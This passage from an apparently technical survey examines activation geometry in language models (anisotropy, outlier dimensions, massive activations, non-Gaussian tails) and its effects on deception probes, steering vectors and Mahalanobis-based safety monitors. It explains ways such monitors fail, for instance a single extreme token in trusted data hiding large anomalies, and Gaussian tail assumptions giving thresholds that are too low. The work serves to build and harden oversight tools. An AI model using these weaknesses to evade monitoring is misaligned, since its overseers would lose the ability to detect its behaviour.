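| SmolLM3-3B | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
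| BLOOM-7.1B | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,702 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 3,477 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B have the same mean cosine, so in both models the squared length of the offset is about 99 times the total variance. But almost all of the variance in Qwen3-8B lies in a plane, while in OPT-6.7B the variance is spread over most of the available directions. The difference remains when the threshold is lowered from 98% to 90%, with 2 components for Qwen3-8B and 2,144 for OPT-6.7B. The software always keeps at least two components, so a single direction might be enough for Qwen3-8B.

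The dominant plane made GMM (Gaussian mixture model) dominance misleading. This measure keeps the components that hold 98% of the variance, fits one Gaussian to each language's tokens, and reports the share of tokens that fit another language's Gaussian better than their own. A high value is meant to show that languages share a representation, but it can also occur when the kept components contain no information about language. The ten Gaussians are then nearly identical, so a token fits its own best about one time in ten and the measure is about 0.90, which is the value for Qwen3-8B.

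Linear probes support this reading. At the layers with high GMM dominance, probes for language performed at chance on the kept components but reached 96% to 99% accuracy on the discarded ones, which together hold less than 2% of the variance. In XGLM-4.5B, by contrast, the kept components included the language information, so nearly every token fitted its own language best. XGLM-4.5B therefore had about the same GMM dominance as OPT-6.7B, a mostly English model with much worse transfer. Reducing activations to their top components before training a probe for deception similarly risks discarding the information the probe needs.

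Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), assesses whether sentences similar to each other in one language are also similar in another. It was almost unrelated to transfer (rank correlation 0.14). Holmström and colleagues attribute this to the narrow cone, but the offset cannot be the reason, because their formula first subtracts the mean of every coordinate. Dominant directions are a more plausible explanation, because CKA adds up squared covariances and so gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance.

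The remaining two measures tracked transfer better. Average neuron-wise correlation rescales each coordinate separately, which removes the offset and stops any one coordinate from dominating. Its correlation with transfer was 0.84, but this came from differences between model families and was not significant within them. Interlingual local overlap (ILO) counts the languages among each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine. Its correlation with transfer was 0.90, and it held within families too. Even this is limited evidence, because there were only five families and one of them contributed a single model.

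ILO uses cosines without centring, but centring changed its peak value by at most 0.010 in any model. When the offset is large, ranking neighbours by cosine is almost the same as ranking them by ordinary distance measured at right angles to m, so compressed cosines can still identify the right neighbours. When the researchers averaged each sentence's tokens first, centring changed the peak by up to 0.127, as expected if averaging makes the offset relatively larger.

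### Proposed causes

Explanations based on token frequency start with the embeddings. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) studies models that use one matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens. Each training step moves the correct token's embedding towards the model's final activation and all other embeddings away from it. A rare token is hardly ever correct, so training pushes its embedding away from nearly every activation. If the activations share an offset, these pushes point in similar directions and the rare tokens' embeddings collect on the opposite side. Gao and colleagues prove that a direction pointing away from all the activations exists exactly when the smallest convex region containing them excludes the origin. Their account thus derives a cone of embeddings from activations that already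 lie to one side of the origin. They added a penalty on cosines between embeddings, which improved predictions, but *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues) proves that the penalty is not sufficient to prevent the problem.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, may also contribute. For a final activation h, the gradient for an output embedding is (p − 1)h if its token is correct and ph otherwise, where p is the probability the model gave the token. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero across the vocabulary, and plain gradient descent cannot move the mean embedding. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Rare tokens have small gradients, so Adam enlarges their updates, and the updates no longer add up to zero.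 *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) identifies this as the root cause of anisotropic embeddings and proposes averaging the size estimates over the vocabulary so that the updates cancel again.

Both explanations concern embeddings, which are weights, and may not extend to activations. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models with different settings. Batch size and weight decay strongly affected how many directions the output embeddings used, but final-layer activations stayed relatively stable.

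Other researchers look for the cause in the architecture. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reports anisotropy in language models whose training objectives should avoid the frequency problem, and in transformers for data other than text. An earlier paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), also reports it in untrained layers and notes that anisotropy does not always track the drift of the mean.

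Attention alone may be enough to cause anisotropy, but anisotropy also occurs without it. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, an architecture that has no attention and carries a running state from token to token. The final states for ten unrelated sentences had a mean cosine of 0.9999. Averages of the same model's token outputs had a mean cosine of only 0.453, so the offset can differ greatly between two places in one network. The paper suggests that all states are pushed towards one direction because every input enters the state through the same projection and decays slowly.

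In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) attribute anisotropy to the structure of language. They argue that syntax favours a few linear directions and that training amplifies directions along which the representations already vary. They show that directions extracted from activations during training capture an unusually large share of the gradient, which supports the amplification claim but does not establish that syntax determined the directions. They also found that frequent tokens' embeddings move less during later training. The correlation between log frequency and movement was about −0.5 in the models that generate text, but −0.2 and 0.1 in two EuroBERT models, which learn by filling in masked words.

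These causes are compatible, and some explain only one of the two departures from isotropy. For instance, the argument about Adam explains why the mean embedding moves but not why variance would concentrate in two directions.

### Whether anisotropy is a defect

In the comparison of multilingual models, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 had the most extreme geometry and the best transfer. This gives little support to the view in early work that anisotropy is a fault that limits what a model can express. Kulkarni and colleagues found that no geometric measure reliably predicted the performance of their small models.

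An offset may be useful. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) describes a 130-million-parameter model whose states have a typical length of 132 and a mean of length 107, which implies an expected cosine of about 0.65 between two states. Still, it takes 1,131 of 2,496 components to cover 90% of the variance around that mean. The state also contains a persistent direction that decodes to token frequencies in the training data. A model could use such a direction as a default prediction and adjust it to the context with the rest of the state.

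Dominant directions can arise because a model separates classes well. For two equally common classes with the same covariance,

Σ = Σ_within + ¼δδᵀ,

where Σ_within is the covariance inside each class. If each class has variance 1 in every direction and the means are 20 apart, the variance along δ is 101. Measured over both classes, the cloud is highly anisotropic. Within each class it is perfectly round, so the mean-difference probe is optimal.

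In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of change in five models answering multiple-choice questions. IsoScore rose through the early layers, peaked, and then fell sharply from one layer to the next as activations formed a cluster for each answer. At this drop in Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of answers decoded directly from the activations rose from 33% to 96% on one data set. Across data sets, prompts and models, steeper drops were associated with higher accuracy (absolute rank correlation 0.84). Easier questions might cause both, so the researchers also intervened to keep isotropy high past the point where it normally drops, and accuracy fell significantly. The intervention also disrupted the clusters, so the experiment does not show whether accuracy depends on low isotropy itself or on the clusters that produce it. Either way, making activations more isotropic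 can destroy information that the model needs.

### Effects on probes, steering vectors and distances

A shared offset cancels in both δ and Σ, so adding m to every activation leaves the Fisher direction and Mahalanobis distances unchanged. A linear probe gives the same outputs if its bias changes from b to b − w · m. A mean cosine of 0.99 is therefore not by itself a reason to distrust any of these methods.

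Methods that don't subtract the mean offset run into problems. The mean activations on deceptive and sycophantic texts may have a cosine near 1 even if the two mean-difference vectors are perpendicular. Edits that remove or rescale part of an activation can also change the offset.

The cancellation also fails if the offset is not constant. If it changes by a vector d between the training and deployment texts, every probe score shifts by w · d. This shift does not change the AUROC on the deployment texts, but a threshold chosen on the training texts may flag far too many or too few of them. Mahalanobis distance is more vulnerable, because a large enough d moves every new activation far from the trusted mean.

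Dominant directions affect more of the methods than the mean offset does, including those that use cosines. After centring, the root-mean-square cosine between unrelated activations is about 1/√k, where k is the effective number of dimensions. This is 0.016 if the variance is spread equally over 4,096 dimensions, but 0.71 if two directions share all of it equally. In the second case, unrelated activations often look very similar or almost opposite.

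Mean differences are also harder to estimate along dominant directions, because the sampling error of δ is largest where the variance is largest. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with variances of 100 and 1 and a true gap of 2 in both coordinates, 50 examples per class give a standard error of 2 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second. A steering vector computed from these examples could easily point the wrong way along the dominant direction. This problem is separate from the mean-difference probe's loss of accuracy, which occurs even when δ is known exactly.

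Fisher probes correct for unequal variances, but shrinkage limits the correction. If two of 4,096 directions hold 98% of the within-class variance, the others have, on average, only 2% of the average variance across all directions. A shrinkage constant near that overall average, which worked best in Sadeghi and Becker's tests, would then be about 50 times the average variance of the other directions. Among those directions, the probe would be close to a plain difference in class means. For such a layer, it is therefore better to tune the constant on held-out data than to rely on the average.

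In anomaly detection, the choice of distance determines how much each direction counts. In the same layer, the two dominant directions contribute 98% of the average squared Euclidean distance from the mean, but only 2 of the 4,096 units of average squared Mahalanobis distance, because each direction contributes 1. Euclidean distance could therefore miss a change such as one in language identity, which lies outside the plane of the two dominant directions in Qwen3-8B. Mahalanobis distance can detect it if the trusted set is large enough to estimate thousands of small variances.

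Centring is a safe correction for cosine similarities, but it does not make them reflect meaning. Shravan (2026) centred the input embeddings of six recent models in *Kronecker Embeddings* and still found that the nearest neighbours of "run" were mostly variants such as "Run", not "running". Part of the remaining anisotropy may come from single coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) argue in *All Bark and No Bite* that any similarity-based analysis has to take these into account.

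Removing the top components is riskier. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, it would remove almost no information about language, because that information lies in other directions. But in the example with class means 20 apart, it would remove the entire difference between the classes. Before removing a component, a developer with labelled data can check whether the classes differ along it.

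## Outlier dimensions and massive activations

A few coordinates of a trained transformer's activations stand out, although in theory no single coordinate is special. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose mean or variance is far larger than the others' across most tokens. A massive activation is an extreme value that appears in a few fixed coordinates at a few tokens, often the first. A developer can avoid massive activations by leaving out those tokens, but an outlier dimension affects nearly every activation.

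### Where the extreme values occur

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found at most four massive activations among the roughly 40,000 numbers that one layer of LLaMA2-7B computed for a short sentence. All of them were in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,000, while the median magnitude was 0.2. In LLaMA2-13B only the first token has massive activations, but in Mixtral-8x7B punctuation marks and words such as "and" and "of" can have them too.

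The same researchers looked for outlier dimensions, which they defined as coordinates that exceed 6 in magnitude at more than 6% of tokens and in more than a quarter of layers. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these coordinates contained massive activations. The two phenomena can overlap in other models. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports outlier dimensions at every position in GPT-2 Medium, with the most extreme values at the first token.

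Kaul and colleagues attribute outlier dimensions mainly to Adam, because it scales each weight's gradient separately, which makes its updates depend on the choice of coordinate axes. They compared small GPT-2 models by kurtosis, which measures how extreme the largest values are and is about 3 for a normal distribution. Kurtosis was 140 after training with Adam and about 3 with plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent produced a worse language model, but a version of Adam that first rotates the gradients removed the outliers without reducing performance.

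### How a few coordinates dominated cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, in which coordinate i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖) for activations u and v. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel used this to find which coordinates made random tokens look alike in four models with 768 coordinates each. They called the outlier dimensions "rogue dimensions", though their values were often most unusual at the first token or at full stops. They also removed the coordinate that contributed most and calculated how much of the variance in the original cosines the new cosines explained.

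| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Variance explained after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | over 99% | 12% |

In BERT, one of the 768 coordinates almost entirely determined which pairs of tokens looked similar. In GPT-2, the top coordinate mostly raised all cosine similarities together, but removing the top three coordinates cut the explained variance to 23%.

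The remedy was to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this against human ratings of word similarity. Agreement improved in every layer of all four models except some early layers of BERT. Before standardisation, the final layers seemed to have lost much of their information about word meaning. Afterwards, they agreed with the ratings about as well as the middle layers did, or better. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions also had very high variance.

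### Why deleting an outlier can damage a model

A coordinate that dominates cosine similarity may be essential to the model or may barely affect its predictions, so its share of the cosine is a poor guide to its importance. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few outlier dimensions significantly disrupted six BERT-family models, although it altered less than 0.0001% of their parameters. The effect varied in four other models, including GPT-2 and XLNet. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers and found that those dominating cosine similarity had very little influence on the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. The mismatch between a coordinate's share of the cosine and its influence on predictions was smaller in BERT.

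Cosine similarity weights a coordinate by the size of its values, whereas later layers multiply it by learned weights. If a coordinate is always 1,000, it pushes every cosine towards 1 and provides no information about the text. But it also adds a constant to each weighted sum in the next layer, like the bias b in w · x + b, and the model learned its other weights with that constant present.

When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive activations in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 69% to 37%, and the model could no longer predict ordinary text. Setting the same four activations to their averages over 100 texts changed accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Zeroing four values of median size did no harm.

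Some outlier dimensions do vary with the text. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) reports that some of them matter most to BERT's predictions in the middle layers, where their correlation with token frequency peaks. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that the last layer of more recent models has outlier dimensions that favour frequent tokens. The other dimensions can together outweigh them when a different word fits the context.

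A developer can therefore rescale or drop such a coordinate in the copy of the activations that a probe reads, but doing so in the running model may break the model.

### How massive activations arise

The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) shows that this map moves the first token towards a particular direction, which triggers the later steps in producing massive activations. The token's meaning hardly matters, since more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position in each of seven Llama and Qwen models. Full stops and line breaks can reach the same direction because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

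The extreme values appear abruptly, usually in one early layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) locates this at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. Before the MLP, a normalisation step called RMSNorm divides the activation by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. In layer 7, the output of this step is much larger for the first token than for other tokens, and the MLP enlarges it much further.

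Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the MLP's response to a single coordinate of its input, the gating channel. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894. In one sequence of five random tokens, the first token had a value of 8.8 there, and the other four had values between −0.8 and 1.0. The MLP computes

W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h),

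where h is the normalised activation, the three W's are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If the gating channel has a large value x, both factors grow in proportion to x, so their product grows with x². In LLaMA-3.2-1B nearly all of this product multiplies one column of W_down, and that column has a few very large entries. The output is then roughly x² times a fixed vector, which explains why the same coordinates always spike together and in nearly the same ratio.

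To test this, Mao and colleagues gave the MLP random inputs. Moving the largest value into coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. They found a gating channel in all six models they examined, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Tokens with massive activations usually become attention sinks, which means they receive a large share of other tokens' attention. Another experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that the channel is not the whole cause. They overwrote the first token's gating value and measured the token's share of attention in the next layer. The share stayed near 0.89 for all values down to −2.5 and fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. A value of zero, which is typical of ordinary tokens, therefore did not remove the sink, so other coordinates of the first token probably contribute.

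Once the extreme values are in the residual stream, they persist because the middle layers typically add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller. One or a few layers near the end cancel them by adding nearly opposite values. Until then, the extreme values account for almost all of the activation's length, so normalisation shrinks everything else and the first tokens of different texts become almost the same vector. Shi and colleagues confirmed this near-constant direction in Qwen3-4B with inputs from several tasks.

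### Whether models need them

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested the idea that outliers arise because the residual stream has to serve as both working memory and final answer. Vemula trained models of 160 and 290 million parameters with two streams, one scratch and one protected. Layers could write to and erase the scratch stream but could only add to the protected stream, from which the model produced its output. If the idea were correct, the protected stream should have had no outliers.

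The protected stream still developed an outlier dimension. In the larger model, the stream's most prominent coordinate had a mean magnitude 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in a standard transformer. It was 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average, whereas the standard model's outlier was about equally large at every token. Penalising additions to the protected stream more heavily raised the first-token ratio to 4.7. Vemula concludes that the outliers probably serve a function.

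The evidence for this is limited. The protected stream receives its content from the scratch stream, and both had their outlier in coordinate 22, so the model may have copied the outlier from the scratch stream. The standard model's outlier was also no larger at the first token than elsewhere, which fits the definition of an outlier dimension better than a massive activation.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that much larger models can do without massive activations. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The standard design had a maximum activation of 3,818 and a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 10.1. Adding a normalisation step after each block cut the maximum to 520, with a perplexity of 9.8, and another variant cut it to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0. This is compatible with the collapse of LLaMA2-7B, because a trained model can depend on massive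 activations even if a model with a different architecture would never have developed them.

One proposed function of massive activations is to make a network more robust. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) argues that large values move activations away from the boundaries where the network's response changes abruptly. In a small GPT model, zeroing the top four activations reduced the share of predictions that survived an adversarial attack from 59% to 2%. It also reduced ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so part of the lost robustness may reflect general damage to the model.

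### Effects on cosines, mean differences and distances

Suppose the first tokens of two texts have the activations (1000, 3, 4) and (1000, 4, −3). The cosine similarity between these activations is 0.99998, but it falls to 0 if the first coordinate is removed.

A mean difference can be misleading when the texts differ in length. Suppose the first coordinate is zero at all other tokens, and each text is averaged over its tokens. The special token then contributes 100 to the average of a 10-token text but only 50 to that of a 20-token text. If the deceptive texts have 10 tokens and the honest ones 20, δ has a first coordinate of 50 that is due only to length. If deception also shifts the second coordinate by 1, δ has a cosine of only 0.02 with that coordinate's axis. When every text has the same length and the same special token, the token's contribution cancels like any other shared offset.

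Steering with this δ would add 50 to the first coordinate of every token. For an ordinary token at (0, 3, 4), this would increase the length from 5 to about 50, and the next normalisation would shrink the other coordinates roughly tenfold. The model's output might change a lot for reasons unrelated to deception.

Logistic regression with a penalty on the weights favours high-variance coordinates. A coordinate that varies by 1,000 needs only a thousandth of the weight of one that varies by 1 to have the same effect on the output, so a penalty on squared weights is a millionth as large for it. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which uses a probe to detect hallucinated answers, standardises activations for this reason.

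Full Mahalanobis distance accounts for each coordinate's spread, so dividing the first coordinate by 1,000 would not change it. However, the covariance estimate is sensitive to outliers. If the first coordinate of 1,000 trusted activations has mean 0 and variance 1, replacing one of those values with 1,000 raises the variance to about 1,000. For a new activation whose first coordinate is 30, that coordinate's contribution to the squared distance then falls from 900 to 0.84. A single special token in the trusted data can therefore hide a large anomaly. If special tokens appear only in the monitored text, they set off false alarms.

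With shrinkage, the distance depends on the scale of each coordinate. If λ is set to the average variance, a single extreme coordinate, like a dominant direction, can raise that average until λ is much larger than the variances of all the other coordinates.

### Excluding tokens, standardising and robust estimates

The simplest way to deal with massive activations is to leave out the tokens that have them. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of tools for breaking the activations of Gemma 2 models into interpretable features, excludes padding and the markers for the beginning and end of a text. This may not be enough, because the first ordinary token usually has the massive activations when there is no beginning marker. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds unusually large activations at repeated tokens. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary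 Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that in DeepSeek-14B, two tokens of the chat template (the fixed text that marks whose turn it is) look normal up to layer 22 and then closely resemble the first token.

That paper identifies such tokens by a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the beginning marker's activation at the same layer. Length is a useful second criterion in models where ordinary activations also have cosines near 1, since the sinks in that paper had activations at least ten times as long as the average token's. Tokens excluded when fitting a detector must also be excluded when using it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained feature-extraction networks on GPT-2 without the longest activations. The networks reconstructed the remaining tokens well, but their error over all tokens was far larger.

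Standardising suits outlier dimensions because they remain whichever tokens are excluded. It changes each weight of a mean-difference probe from δᵢ to δᵢ/σᵢ² in the original coordinates, where δᵢ is the difference between the class means in coordinate i and σᵢ is that coordinate's standard deviation. This is close to a Fisher probe that ignores correlations. Special tokens should be excluded before standardising, because a single one can inflate σᵢ and make the coordinate almost useless to the probe.

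*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on a safety method. It uses a mean-difference probe to find an answer that a model knows but conceals. On Gemma-3, standardising the activations raised recognition of the concealed answer from 0.389 to 0.735. The probe reads the tokens of the answer options rather than the start of the prompt, so the improvement probably comes from correcting outlier dimensions.

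The separate effect of excluding tokens is less clear. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and drops the beginning marker and whitespace before averaging. It does not isolate the effect of dropping the marker, but it reports that changing how files encoded line breaks reversed the sign of a main result. Averaged probes can evidently be sensitive to tokens unrelated to the concept.

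For Mahalanobis detectors, robust estimates limit the influence of extreme points, for example by using medians instead of means. In the example with 1,000 trusted activations, a median-based estimate of spread would barely change. Shrinkage instead compensates for having too little data. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to detecting requests that a dialogue system was not built to handle. Its results concern small samples in that task, so they do not establish how well a safety monitor would tolerate massive activations in its trusted data.

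## Gaussianity: tails, norms and clusters

Excluding special tokens and standardising coordinates can correct the scale of activations, but not the shape of their distribution. A Gaussian distribution has thin tails and a single centre, and in high dimensions nearly all of its points lie at about the same distance from that centre. Activations can lack any of these properties, and each missing property affects the methods differently.

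### Four claims about shape

The statement that activations are Gaussian can mean any of the following:

- Each coordinate follows a normal distribution.
- The projection onto each direction follows a normal distribution.
- Each class of activations follows a multivariate normal distribution.
- All trusted data together follow one multivariate normal distribution.

By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the claim that the projection onto every direction is exactly normal implies that the data are jointly Gaussian. Nobody can check every direction, so in practice the claim is that most projections are approximately normal.

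The activations of each class and the trusted data as a whole usually cannot both be Gaussian, because a mixture of Gaussian classes with different means is not itself Gaussian. The 2018 detector for image classifiers by Lee, Lee and colleagues assumes that each class is Gaussian and that all classes share a covariance matrix. A detector with a single trusted mean treats all the trusted data as one cluster.

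A class can have normally distributed coordinates without being jointly Gaussian. Suppose the first coordinate x is standard normal and the second is either x or −x, chosen with equal probability and independently of x. Both coordinates are normal, but every point lies on one of two diagonal lines. The projection onto (0.71, 0.71) is exactly zero half the time, which is impossible for a normal variable with positive variance.

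The covariance matrix of these points is the identity, so whitening changes nothing and Mahalanobis distance equals ordinary distance. The point (0.5, 0) lies on neither line, so it never occurs, yet its squared distance of 0.25 is lower than that of 72% of the real data. Whitening removes correlations, but the second coordinate still depends on the first, and Mahalanobis distance ignores that dependence.

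### Why most projections look Gaussian

If 4,096 independent coordinates each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability, no single coordinate is close to normal, but the projection onto the direction with equal weights of 1/64 is. This projection is a sum of 4,096 small independent terms, so it is nearly normal by the central limit theorem.

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1984 that, even without independence, most projections of a high-dimensional data set are close to normal if the vectors have nearly equal lengths and most pairs are nearly perpendicular. This is because projecting a fixed vector of length r onto a random direction in d dimensions gives a roughly normal value with variance r²/d. If all vectors have the same length, their projections onto a typical direction therefore form one normal curve.

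If the vectors differ in length, their projections form a mixture of wide and narrow normal curves, which has heavy tails. For example, if half the vectors are twice as long as the others, the kurtosis of a typical projection rises from 3 to about 4.1. Heavy tails along random directions suggest that lengths vary.

A normal-looking projection can also hide clusters. Suppose the data form two round clusters with variance 1 in each of 4,096 directions, centred at 10 and −10 along a direction v. A random direction typically has a component of only about 1/64 along v, so the centres project to about 0.16 and −0.16, and the two clusters merge into one bell curve. Along v, the centres are 20 standard deviations apart. Developers choose probe directions because classes differ along them, so random projections are a poor guide to how the data are distributed along those directions.

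### Histograms from language models

*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) plots the values that Llama-3-8B computes on web text at four points in each of three layers. The values entering the attention module and the MLP were roughly Gaussian. Those inside the modules looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. About 0.35% of Laplace values lie more than four standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.006% of Gaussian values. Some activations also contained outliers.

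Liu and colleagues judged the shapes by eye and do not claim to explain them. They point out that a Gaussian vector multiplied by an independent Gaussian matrix follows a generalised Laplace distribution. In a trained model, however, the weights and activations are not independent.

Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, found similar bell shapes with a few heavy-tailed outliers in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They also examined queries, the vectors that an attention module compares with a stored key for each earlier token. Attention to a key k grows with e^(q·k/√d), where q is the query and d its number of coordinates. If queries are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the average of this quantity is

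exp(μ·k/√d + kᵀΣk/(2d)).

The formula can be used to estimate which keys future tokens will need and delete the rest. Deleting half of the keys lowered scores on a long-text benchmark slightly, from 95.3 to 94.7 for Qwen3 8B and from 95.2 to 92.7 for Gemma 3 12B. The method needs only a good ranking of the keys, so these results provide little evidence about the tails.

A histogram that combines all coordinates of a layer is weak evidence even about single coordinates. If every token had the same activation, the histogram would show the distribution of values in that one vector, and it could still be bell-shaped. At a layer where random pairs of activations have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the histogram mostly reflects the shared mean. It can also centre on zero when the mean offset is large, because positive and negative coordinates balance.

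The probe studies discussed earlier give more direct but mixed evidence. Most of Ying and colleagues' probe scores were roughly Gaussian, while Lee, Seo and Lim's tests rejected normality for every class. These findings are compatible, since a class can deviate from a joint Gaussian while its projection onto one probe direction is nearly normal.

A formal normality test also checks whether a deviation is larger than chance would produce, which depends heavily on the sample size. The standard error of an estimated kurtosis is about √(24/n) for n normal values. With a million values, a harmless kurtosis of 3.02 is four standard errors from the normal value of 3. With 100 values, a kurtosis of 3.9 is less than two standard errors away and would pass. The size of the deviation is therefore more informative than whether the test rejects normality.

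### Heavy tails and rare events

Tails matter most when a developer wants the probability of a very unlikely event. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated how often random inputs make a small language model choose a particular token. The tokens had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, so ordinary sampling would need billions of inputs.

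Their method instead whitens the activations just before the output step and fits a distribution to them. It starts with a population of activations, keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target token, and copies and moves these according to the fitted distribution. It repeats the selection until the remaining activations produce the token. If this takes 20 rounds, the estimated probability is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. The estimate depends on the tails of the fitted distribution, because the target region lies far from typical activations.

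Parulekar and Liu compared a Gaussian with several Student-t distributions, whose tails get heavier as the degrees-of-freedom parameter falls. A Gaussian coordinate exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws, while a Student-t coordinate with 5 degrees of freedom does so about once in a thousand. They counted an estimate as a failure if it was at least 1,000 times too low. The table gives the results for "hex", the hardest type of input.

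| Fitted distribution | Failures among 12 target tokens |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 11 (92%) |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 (50%) |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1 (8%) |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0 |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom, with a shared tail | 0 |

The difference between 11 failures and one is large, but the test used one run per token on a two-layer model with 512 coordinates. The choice of distribution made little difference for the other two types of input. The last three rows differ by a single token, so they do not show which heavy-tailed distribution is best.

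The shared tail in the last row means that one random factor scales the whole activation, so its coordinates tend to be extreme together and its norm varies. In the other rows, each coordinate is extreme independently, so the extremes largely average out in the norm when the vector has many coordinates.

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by setting an anomaly detector's threshold from held-out trusted data. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the distance that 1% of held-out activations exceed, whatever their distribution. But a monitor that handles millions of requests a day may need a false alarm rate of one in a million, and estimating that threshold directly takes several million trusted examples. With fewer examples, developers have to extrapolate, and assuming a Gaussian tail can give a threshold that is far too low.

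### The length of a Gaussian vector

Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is the sum of the squared coordinates. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean 4,096, variance 8,192 and a standard deviation of about 90. The vector's length is therefore almost always between 62 and 66.

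Lengthening a typical vector by 5% without changing its direction multiplies its squared distance by 1.1025, to about 4,516. This is 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, and only about one in 300,000 vectors from this distribution would exceed it.

A shift of 20 standard deviations in a single direction adds about 400 to the squared distance, slightly less than the 5% change in length does. If the lengths of trusted activations varied by 5%, the squared distance would have a standard deviation of about 420, so even that shift would be within the normal range.

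Shortening the vector by 5% instead lowers its squared distance to about 3,697, which is 4.4 standard deviations below the mean. A detector that flags only large distances would rank this vector as more normal than almost all vectors from the distribution. It would rank the centre of the cloud, where the distance is zero, as the most normal point, although practically none of those vectors lie near it.

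A mean offset makes squared distance more sensitive to a vector's length. If the same cloud has an offset of length 637, which produces a mean cosine of 0.99, lengthening a vector by 5% from the origin also moves it 32 units along the offset. Its squared distance from the mean rises by about 1,430, or 16 standard deviations.

### Mahalanobis distance in 44 image classifiers

The most thorough test of these assumptions comes from image classifiers. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied 44 publicly available models trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They used the detector of Lee, Lee and colleagues to measure the distance from each image's activations, taken just before the output, to the nearest class. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ImageNet images and measured how many images belonging to none of the classes the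 detector also accepted.

The detector's results differed greatly between similar classifiers. On a set of foreign images called NINCO, it wrongly accepted 58.2% with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image as tokens. SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier. Müller and Hein suspected that its activations violated the detector's Gaussian assumptions, and checked this in several ways.

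They began with length. For a Gaussian vector with mean μ and covariance Σ, the squared length averages tr Σ + ‖μ‖². Their lemma applies Chebyshev's inequality to show that the probability of a deviation of at least ε from this average is no more than V/ε², where V is the variance of the squared length. Their expression for V simplifies to

V = Σᵢ (2λᵢ² + 4μᵢ²λᵢ),

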